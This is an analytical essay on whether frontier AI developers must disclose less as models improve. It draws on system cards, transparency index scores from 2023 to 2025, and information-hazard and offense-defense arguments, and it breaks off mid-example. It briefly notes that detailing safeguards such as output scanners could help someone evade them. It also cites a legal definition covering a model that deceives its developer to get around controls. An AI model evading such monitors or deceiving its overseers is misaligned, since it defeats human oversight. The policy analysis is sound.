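# Must AI Developers Disclose Less as Their Models Become More Capable?

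## What developers can disclose, and what would make a decline unavoidable

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude families. A developer makes one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People outside the company can often use the model, but they depend largely on the developer to learn how it built the model, what dangerous things the model can do and where the safeguards fail. Disclosure means giving such information, or information the model has produced, to someone outside the company.

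Disclosure helps users judge when to rely on a model and lets researchers repeat the developer's tests and look for faults in them. Regulators need it to write rules that fit what developers do. Rivals can use it to avoid repeating one another's accidents and to copy one another's methods.

One argument holds that developers must disclose less as their models improve, because information about a weak model can hardly hurt anyone, while the same information about a strong one might help an attacker or a thief. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, separates two questions about the design of transparency rules: what developers should disclose, and to whom. The argument for less disclosure needs to separate them too, because posting a model's weights on the internet is very different from showing a test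 result to a regulator.

### System cards

Developers publish much of what they disclose in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The system card grew out of the model card, a record of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted the card to state what a model was for, what it was not for and how well it worked on different groups of people, so that buyers would learn about its errors before using it. They wrote that the card's basic details need not "reveal proprietary training techniques".

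The change from "model" to "system" reflects how people usually encounter a model, which is inside a product with filters and monitoring around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises along the path from data to model to product, so documenting the model alone misses some of it.

The length of a model card is a poor guide to how many kinds of information it discloses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas, including cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and the model's tendency to deceive. Its section on training data and process takes up less than a page and describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. Cards also vary a good deal between developers.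 *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

### Six kinds of information

A model's weights are the most consequential thing a developer can disclose. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on frontier models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted in training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Once a developer hands over the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone who has all of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

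Training methods and data include the code, the settings, the sources of text and the amount of computation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists training code, settings and technical papers among the "components for replication", and notes that developers may withhold them because of concerns about competition as well as misuse. Facts about data can also serve purposes other than replication, such as showing whether the developer had permission to use copyrighted work or whether someone could have planted harmful material in the training set.

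Developers can disclose test results, which cover what a model can do and how it behaves, at different levels of detail. They can announce that the model crossed a danger threshold, publish its score, or release the test questions along with the model's answers. For a test on biological weapons, a would-be attacker would learn much only from the questions and answers.

For safeguards, too, the level of detail disclosed matters more than the topic. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguished alignment practices, which shape a model's general behavior, from safeguards that catch particular violations, such as a program that scans the model's output. They argued that explaining an alignment practice will generally not expose a weakness, whereas explaining exactly how a scanner works might show someone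 how to get past it. They based this on reasoning about what an adversary could do with each kind of description, not on measured attacks, and the two kinds will sometimes be hard to tell apart.

The California law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) preferred a wider definition that includes near misses. Much of the learning comes from near misses, as in aviation, but companies can more easily keep them quiet.

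Finally, developers could disclose the discoveries their models make. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. That finding is a test result, but the flaws themselves are discoveries about other people's software, not about the model. A discovery can also be a mathematical proof or a new drug molecule, so it makes little sense to ask whether discoveries as a class are safe to publish.

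### Four audiences

Public disclosure reaches everyone, including rivals and attackers, and a developer cannot reverse it. It also reaches people no official would have thought to consult. Bommasani and colleagues favoured public disclosure in many cases because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology.

Vetted researchers are outsiders whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not the details of how a developer trains its models. Rival developers could receive the same safety information if they contributed their own.

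Auditors check a developer's claims against evidence inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. The paper sets out four options for what auditors may then tell the public: nothing, only that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Under the first option, a developer could be completely open with its auditor while the public learned nothing.

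Governments can act on what they learn by changing the law or ordering a developer to stop. Kolt and colleagues would give governments the most information, including descriptions of training runs still in progress. They say a government body receiving it needs the ability to keep secrets, the expertise to understand the material, the authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. An agency without these qualities might leak the information or file it without acting on it, so the safety of disclosing to a government depends on which agency receives the information.

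Developers can disclose the same fact in more detail to some audiences than to others. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies its code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Office can request the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, 10^25, and companies that build products on the model do not get the figure. The code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, only encourages developers to consider making some of their documentation public.

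### Access is a separate decision

Access is the ability to use, test or download a model, as distinct from learning facts about it. Solaiman divided access into six levels: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's own site, available to programmers through an interface, downloadable, and fully open with all components. Outsiders may not know that a fully closed model exists.

A developer can disclose a lot about a model while restricting access to it, or disclose little about a model that anyone can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a model that the public could not use. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated all three as relatively opaque. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and share a system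 card, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain dangerous tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic directly offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities while putting details of its tests in a public system card.

Weights are the exception, because publishing them also gives people access to the model. Even then, most people may not be able to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are free to download, would take at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, not including the servers.

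The two decisions are also not fully independent, because people who can query a model can sometimes work out what its developer has not disclosed. Solaiman recounted that EleutherAI, a research collective, determined the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by using the company's API. Restricting access therefore also protects some information, and a developer that cites safety when it restricts a model may gain commercially as well.

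### The tradeoff in symbols

Take an item *i*, an audience *a* and a level of capability *c*. Let B(*i*, *a*, *c*) be the benefit of disclosing the item to that audience, and H(*i*, *a*, *c*) the harm, in each case counting only the difference from keeping the item back. The safe set is

S(*c*) = { (*i*, *a*) : B(*i*, *a*, *c*) > H(*i*, *a*, *c*) }

or, in words, every pairing of item and audience for which the benefit exceeds the harm. The tradeoff claim is that S(*c*) shrinks as *c* grows. Nobody can measure B and H with much precision. The formula is still useful for seeing what an argument for secrecy has to establish.

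An item drops out of the safe set only when the harm of publishing it exceeds the benefit, so rising harm alone doesn't show that developers must disclose less. Benefits may well grow with capability too, because a regulator has more reason to want facts about a model that could do more damage. Suppose publishing a test result does 10 units of good and 4 of harm for one model, and 30 units of good and 20 of harm for its successor. The harm is five times as large, but the result is still safe to publish because the good outweighs it.

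Harm includes information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, but only to the extent that disclosure adds to them. Repeating what anyone can find in a library adds almost nothing. The California law applies a similar test to what AI models produce. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

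The safe set also depends on whose losses are counted in H, so a company and a regulator could agree about every fact and still arrive at different safe sets. When rivals learn from what a company discloses, the company bears what economists call a proprietary cost. The company will naturally include that cost in H. A regulator might leave it out, or even count the rivals' gain as a benefit if it leads to cheaper or safer products.

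Because S pairs items with audiences, an item can drop out of S for one audience and stay in it for another. The working details of a safeguard, for example, may become too dangerous to publish but remain safe to show to an auditor. Redaction, which removes part of a document before it reaches a wider audience, can split an unsafe item into a safe part and an unsafe part.

### What "less" means

The word "shrinks" is ambiguous, because a more capable model usually gives its developer more to disclose. The developer has more abilities to test and more safeguards to describe, and the model may make discoveries that its predecessor could not. In the following invented example, the public is the only audience, and an item is "hazardous" if its harm is at least as great as its benefit.

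| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosable items | 100 | 300 |
| Hazardous items | 5 | 45 |
| Safe items | 95 | 255 |
| Safe share | 95% | 85% |

The number of items the developer can safely disclose has more than doubled, but their share of the total has fallen by ten percentage points, and the developer now has nine times as many items to withhold. The number of safe items would fall only if more than 205 of the later model's 300 items, or over 68%, were hazardous.

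A third comparison keeps the list of items fixed. Suppose all 100 of the earlier model's items have a counterpart in the later one, and 10 of those counterparts are hazardous. Then 90 of the 100 are safe, down from 95, although the total number of safe items has risen to 255. This is the fairest way to test whether capability makes a given kind of disclosure more dangerous, but it leaves out items that are new in the later model.

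None of the three measures accounts for how important each item is. If the 45 hazardous items include the weights and the training method, the public may understand the later model less well than the earlier one, despite the 160 additional safe items. But an argument that shows only a falling share does not rule out publishing more with every model.

### Three theses

People who say that developers must disclose less can mean three different things. The strong thesis is that the safe set S(*c*) must shrink as capability rises, whatever achievable changes people make to laws, incentives, institutions or anything else outside the model. The conditional thesis is that disclosure falls with capability under present incentives and institutions, which people could change. For example, there may not yet be an agency that can keep the information secure, or a company that publishes its methods may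 lose customers to one that does not. The choice thesis is that developers have decided to disclose much less than the safe set allows today.

The choice thesis is compatible with either of the others. The safe set could be shrinking while developers still disclose much less than it allows. The choice and conditional theses differ on what would happen to a developer that became more open on its own. If present conditions are the obstacle, that developer would lose a great deal or find no one fit to receive the information. If the obstacle is mostly choice, it could begin tomorrow and lose little.

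The best evidence for the strong thesis would be important information that, as models improve, becomes too dangerous to share with anyone, even a secure government office, and even after redaction and delay. Because the thesis covers all institutions, one well-documented arrangement in which safe disclosure held steady or grew as capability rose would be strong evidence against it. A defender who replies that the arrangement will fail at the next level of capability may be right, but would need separate evidence for that prediction.

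The best test of the conditional thesis is a case in which incentives or institutions change but capability does not. The thesis gains support if developers disclose more once a rule binds all of them at the same time, or once there is a trustworthy recipient for the information. It loses support if they still withhold just as much, or if developers with no commercial rivals are equally secretive.

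If the choice thesis is right, developers with similar models will disclose very different amounts, and the more open ones will neither cause nor suffer much harm as a result. Wan and colleagues attributed the differences between companies mainly to the priority each placed on transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures. This gives the thesis some support, but the companies also differed in their customers and in how capable their models were. A leak or publication would count against the thesis if it gave attackers real help of a kind that other developers had been right to withhold. Such evidence is hard to collect because attackers seldom explain where they learned their methods.

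## Whether disclosure has fallen as models improved

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest record of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published it three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people can build many products. In each edition, the researchers score each company by how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies.

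Wan and colleagues' 2025 edition groups the indicators by stage. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor, computation and money. Thirty "model" indicators cover its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover how people use the model and how the company enforces its rules. To earn the point for training computation, a company must publish the amount it used in the final training run. To earn the point for risk evaluation, it must test the model's risks before release and publish the results at release.

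Two researchers separately judged each company on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent every company its draft score and considered its objections, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Every item counts equally toward the score, so a company earns one point for naming its cloud provider and one for releasing the model's weights. The index also covers only public disclosure, so a company earns no points for information it gives privately to an auditor or a government.

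### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026. Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost points. AI21 Labs is listed with a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives its loss only as less than ten points.

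| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |

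Mistral, a French developer, lost all 15 of its upstream points and others elsewhere. Meta lost 8 points upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream. IBM gained in all three areas and satisfied every upstream indicator. Across the whole index, it met six indicators that no other company met.

### Why the fall is hard to read

Part of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. In 2025 they added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The nine returning companies averaged 49, down from about 55 the year before. Their scores fell by only five or six points, roughly a third of the overall drop.

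The researchers also changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and 9 were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have gained or lost points.

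The researchers twice changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 companies on the same 100 indicators. Those reports could include unpublished facts, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from this change of method. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies they approached agreed to submit a report, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024.

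Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the other six averaged 25. Some of the gap reflects facts that only an insider could supply, such as an organisation chart. But the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that depend on public material, such as published code or terms of use. They satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. Declining to take part may be a sign that a company has become less open, or it may mean that nobody had time, the reason one company gave.

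The starting year also affects the result. Six companies were in all three editions, and their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, while AI models became far more capable. Most of that gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon. The scores of the other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell by about six points on average, and Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

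### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues also made a stricter comparison by following the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators. They used it to look for examples and did not calculate a new average. Together with other cases in the paper, these examples show that some companies withdrew information, whatever the effect of the new scoring.

In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but it gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power but later stopped naming a provider. Meta had reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For its next flagship model, it disclosed the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

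Meta also listed the kinds of requests Llama 2 should refuse, but published no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse, and how repeated violations could lead to a warning or a ban. Its card for o3, a 2025 model, included much less about enforcement. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from a downloadable model to a closed one, a decision about access as well as disclosure.

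Few of these facts look dangerous to disclose. An attacker would gain little from a carbon estimate or the name of a cloud provider. A description of misuse detection might help someone evade detection, but OpenAI's earlier account was general. Rivals might learn more than attackers from the size of a dataset or a computing cluster.

The companies gave reasons for withholding some of the information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantage. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons. It argued that details about training data could help someone poison the data, and that computation figures could expose trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier.

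Companies disclosed more on one security topic, how they protect their model weights from theft. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the US government that included this protection. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they provided it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues judged that disclosing this much detail reduced security little or not at all, and noted that Anthropic and Google had both met the standard.

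### The most capable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the most capable models are now the least transparent. It used a list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects them for performance, historical importance or citations. Of 95 notable models from 2025, developers released 80 without training code and only 4 with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size.

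The report does not count the models released without parameter counts or training data sizes, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld both figures, along with training time, for several of their most resource-intensive models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this understates the real growth because the leading companies have stopped reporting. Training computation, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

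The finding is well supported for information about how companies build their models. Wan and colleagues likewise found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models that probably used the most. But the report describes what large developers withhold and does not correlate capability with disclosure. Epoch's list is also a selection of models, and the kinds of models selected can change from year to year.

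The order is almost reversed for information about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. Meta received a D+; Alibaba, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received a D; and DeepSeek and Mistral each received a D−. Apart from xAI, the companies with the most capable models received the best grades.

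### Capability or business model

IBM scored 95 on the 2025 transparency index and xAI scored 14. xAI's Grok 3 was much more capable than IBM's model, so the scores fit the idea that developers disclose less as their models improve, but they also fit a commercial explanation. IBM sells its models to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on them and may want evidence about data and testing before they buy, while members of the public seldom ask a chatbot's maker where it got its training data.

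The four companies that Wan and colleagues classed as enterprise-focused (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points. Seven companies that served both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer-focused companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap was widest upstream, where the enterprise group earned about five times as many points as the others.

But the three highest scorers also make relatively small models. IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its models at $7 million to $8 million, far less than a frontier model costs. No enterprise-focused company in the index had one of the most capable models of 2025. Amazon, the largest of the four, scored only 39. This sample can't show whether IBM would remain as open if it had a frontier model to protect.

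Comparing only the seven companies that served both markets holds the business model roughly constant. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, ahead of DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, Mistral at 18 and xAI at 14. In general, the companies with better models disclosed more, though xAI was again an exception. But DeepSeek disclosed more about its data and computation than OpenAI or Anthropic, each of which earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points.

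Scores also varied widely among developers that let anyone download their models. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The three low scorers had stronger models than the two high scorers, but they also had different customers, so either difference could again explain the gap.

Two other findings suggest that disclosure depends more on the developer than on the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety terms in a model's card depended more on who made the model than on its popularity or technical characteristics. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, and according to Stanford HAI, its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B model matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. These results do not make OLMo a frontier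 model, but they show that a developer can disclose nearly everything and still come close to a recent leader on some tasks.

### The growth of system cards

While companies disclosed less about how they built their models, some published far more about how the models behaved. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews new models, put the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few months earlier. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, had 232 pages, according to *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, later that year, had more than 200 pages.

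OpenAI's cards also devoted much space to dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the card for o3 and o4-mini was 31.5 pages long. Sixteen of those pages covered frontier risks, meaning the most severe harms the models might cause or assist, and five covered tests by outside organisations.

The range of topics also widened. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces how OpenAI documented successive models. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 was a research report that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters. The GPT-4 report of 2023 combined benchmark results with safety information and a list of limitations, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, citing competition and safety. When GPT-4o added speech in 2024, its system card covered voice cloning and speaker identification. By 2026 Anthropic's cards covered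 honesty and evasion, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview included a psychologist's assessment of the model.

Afridi and colleagues found that OpenAI shared less technical detail as people put its models to more uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 was three times as long as its predecessor, but Willison found that it described the training data as vaguely as usual. The company was still using a similar description more than a year later.

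The longer cards are also less useful to outsiders than you might expect from their length. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 published risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM gave enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none made it reproducible.

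Companies seldom report results on shared tests of safety, fairness and related qualities. Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' results on common benchmarks of this kind and found most of them missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Most of these models did have results on widely used benchmarks of mathematics, science or programming. The companies also run their own safety tests, but these private tests are harder to compare across companies than shared ones would be.

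A longer card can also omit something that an earlier one included. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Training data is contaminated when it includes test questions, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Simula also concluded that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify its results and understated some declines in safety. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, but rated Anthropic above both for disclosing contamination.

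### Late and missing cards

A model card can inform people's first decisions about a model only if the developer publishes it in time. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the most capable model yet, but had not published a card when Fortune (2025) reported the omission in April. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google regarded the release as a preview and promised a full technical report once the model family was generally available. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay led British lawmakers to question the company, and that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4.

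xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no card in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That explanation would not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI released in March 2026. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that it had no card of its own, and that the same had been true of OpenAI's Pro versions since o3-pro. These versions are probably the ordinary model with more computing time for each answer, so the ordinary model's card covers much of what a reader needs. But the extra computing time can also raise dangerous abilities above the levels that the card reports.

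Missing cards are common outside the companies with the best language models. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Of those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and on child sexual abuse material. The companies may still have had safeguards they did not describe.

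*AI Transparency Atlas* found that developers also rarely update a model's card after major changes to its abilities, training or safeguards, so a card that was accurate at release can become misleading. Legal duties have not removed the gaps either. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted about 20 models without the training-data summary that EU law requires.

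Companies still answer some questions about safety. In December 2025, as participation in the transparency index fell, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had completed the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time. Several of the companies that release cards late or omit details still disclose more about risk than most of their smaller rivals.

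### Which kinds of information fell and which rose

Disclosure has declined most clearly on how companies build their models. Leading developers have largely stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time, and fewer developers release training code. About half the companies in the 2025 index described the stages and aims of training, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Disclosure about the sources of training data and the social effects of AI has been poor since 2023, so it had less room to fall.

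AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, now publish more about their models' dangerous abilities and safety tests. More companies also describe how they protect their model weights. These gains vary by company, and outsiders cannot reproduce most of the new test results. The index covers only public disclosure, so it does not measure whether companies now tell auditors and governments more or less.

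The 2025 index covers 13 companies, too few to settle whether capability causes secrecy. If the companies' capability scores had a correlation of −0.5 with disclosure, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.82 to +0.07, which includes both a very strong negative relationship and none at all. That interval also assumes that the companies are independent cases. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI on 85, so the 13 companies provide less evidence than 13 independent cases would.

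IBM and Writer disclosed more in 2025 than in 2024 while their models improved, so improving a model does not always reduce a company's total disclosure. However, neither company had a frontier model, so their scores do not rule out the view that secrecy begins only above a certain level of capability. The frontier companies are a better test of that view, and they disclosed less about training and more about risk.

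## The misuse argument: when publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI and Google have both cited safety or security as a reason for withholding details of how they build their models. The general form of this argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable models can do more harm.
2. Information about a model helps people do that harm.
3. As models improve, the help to attackers outgrows the help to defenders.
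4. So developers can safely say less.

There is good evidence that more capable models can do more harm, at least in computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen. But information about a model doesn't necessarily become more dangerous when the model does.

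### True information that causes harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangerous information partly by how specific it is. A data hazard comes from precise details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, which helps an attacker see which of many options are worth pursuing.

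AI developers can create all of these hazards. Model weights and working attack methods are data hazards. Anthropic and OpenAI risked creating an idea hazard in December 2026 when they announced that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, although they restricted access to the details. A system card that ranked the threats its developer feared most could create an attention hazard, even if textbooks already described every threat.

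Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a developer published biology results in every system card and then stopped, readers might guess that the new results were too dangerous to publish.

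Bostrom's catalogue shows how information about AI could help attackers. He did not try to estimate how often such harm occurs or weigh it against the benefits of information.

Much of the danger may also come from the model itself rather than from what is published about it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs access to a capable model and has little use for its system card. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that powerful AI could cause severe and even irreversible harm, yet they recommended more public information about safety and security practices and pre-release testing. These positions are consistent if such information adds little to what an attacker could get from the model.

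AISI's concern about open-weight models is also mainly about access, because a developer can't control who uses weights it has released. Disclosing less in the system card wouldn't change that.

This reply works best for test scores and general accounts of risk, and less well for the details of a safeguard. It doesn't cover a model's discoveries, because a person who reads about a software flaw can exploit it without using the model that found it.

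### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offered a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain from publication. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads someone to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile.

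Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software carried over to AI research. They looked only at the "security value of disclosure", meaning how disclosure affects deliberate misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Another lab might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every lab could use the others as an excuse to publish.

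They also asked whether attackers could understand and use the knowledge. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or years of training. Knowledge meant for defense, such as the design of a detection system, can also help attackers.

Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A hostile government with its own AI researchers may be above this zone, and a complete novice below it. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A scientific insight is most useful to experts, code helps people who could not write it themselves, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training.

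Defenders also benefit only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can apply it. They then need a fix that works and a practical way to spread it. Software does well on both counts, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other fields do worse:

- Scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so publishing how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to a defence. Biologists had to consider this in the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers.
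- In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building at a time.
- A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI were closer to these cases than to software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Automatic detection also has limits. Grover's developers, whose model wrote fake news articles, found that after a detector filtered out some articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

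In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They left out every benefit unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy. The misuse argument also requires that the balance worsen as models improve, but they compared fields at one point in time and did not argue that it does.

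Their examples in 2020 were mainly fake text and voices. Hacking has since become one of the main concerns about frontier models, and software is the field where they thought disclosure most often helped defenders.

### An example with three items

The effect of rising capability is easier to see with some algebra. Suppose that publishing an item is expected to cause *a* extra attacks and prevent *r* attacks, that each attack does damage *d*, and that the item has other benefits worth *G*. Then the total benefit is *G* + *dr*, the harm is *da*, and the item is safe to publish when

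*G* > *d*(*a* − *r*)

If the item prevents more attacks than it causes, the case for publishing gets stronger as attacks become more damaging. If it causes more than it prevents, publishing it is safe only while *d* is below *G*/(*a* − *r*). Shevlane and Dafoe similarly wrote that higher stakes amplify the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad.

The algebra also shows that the misuse argument doesn't need its third premise, that attackers gain a growing advantage from an item. A constant advantage is enough if the damage keeps rising and the other benefits do not.

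In the following invented example, an attack does 10 units of damage with the earlier model and 100 with the later one. A figure of 0.1 attacks means one attack for every ten such publications.

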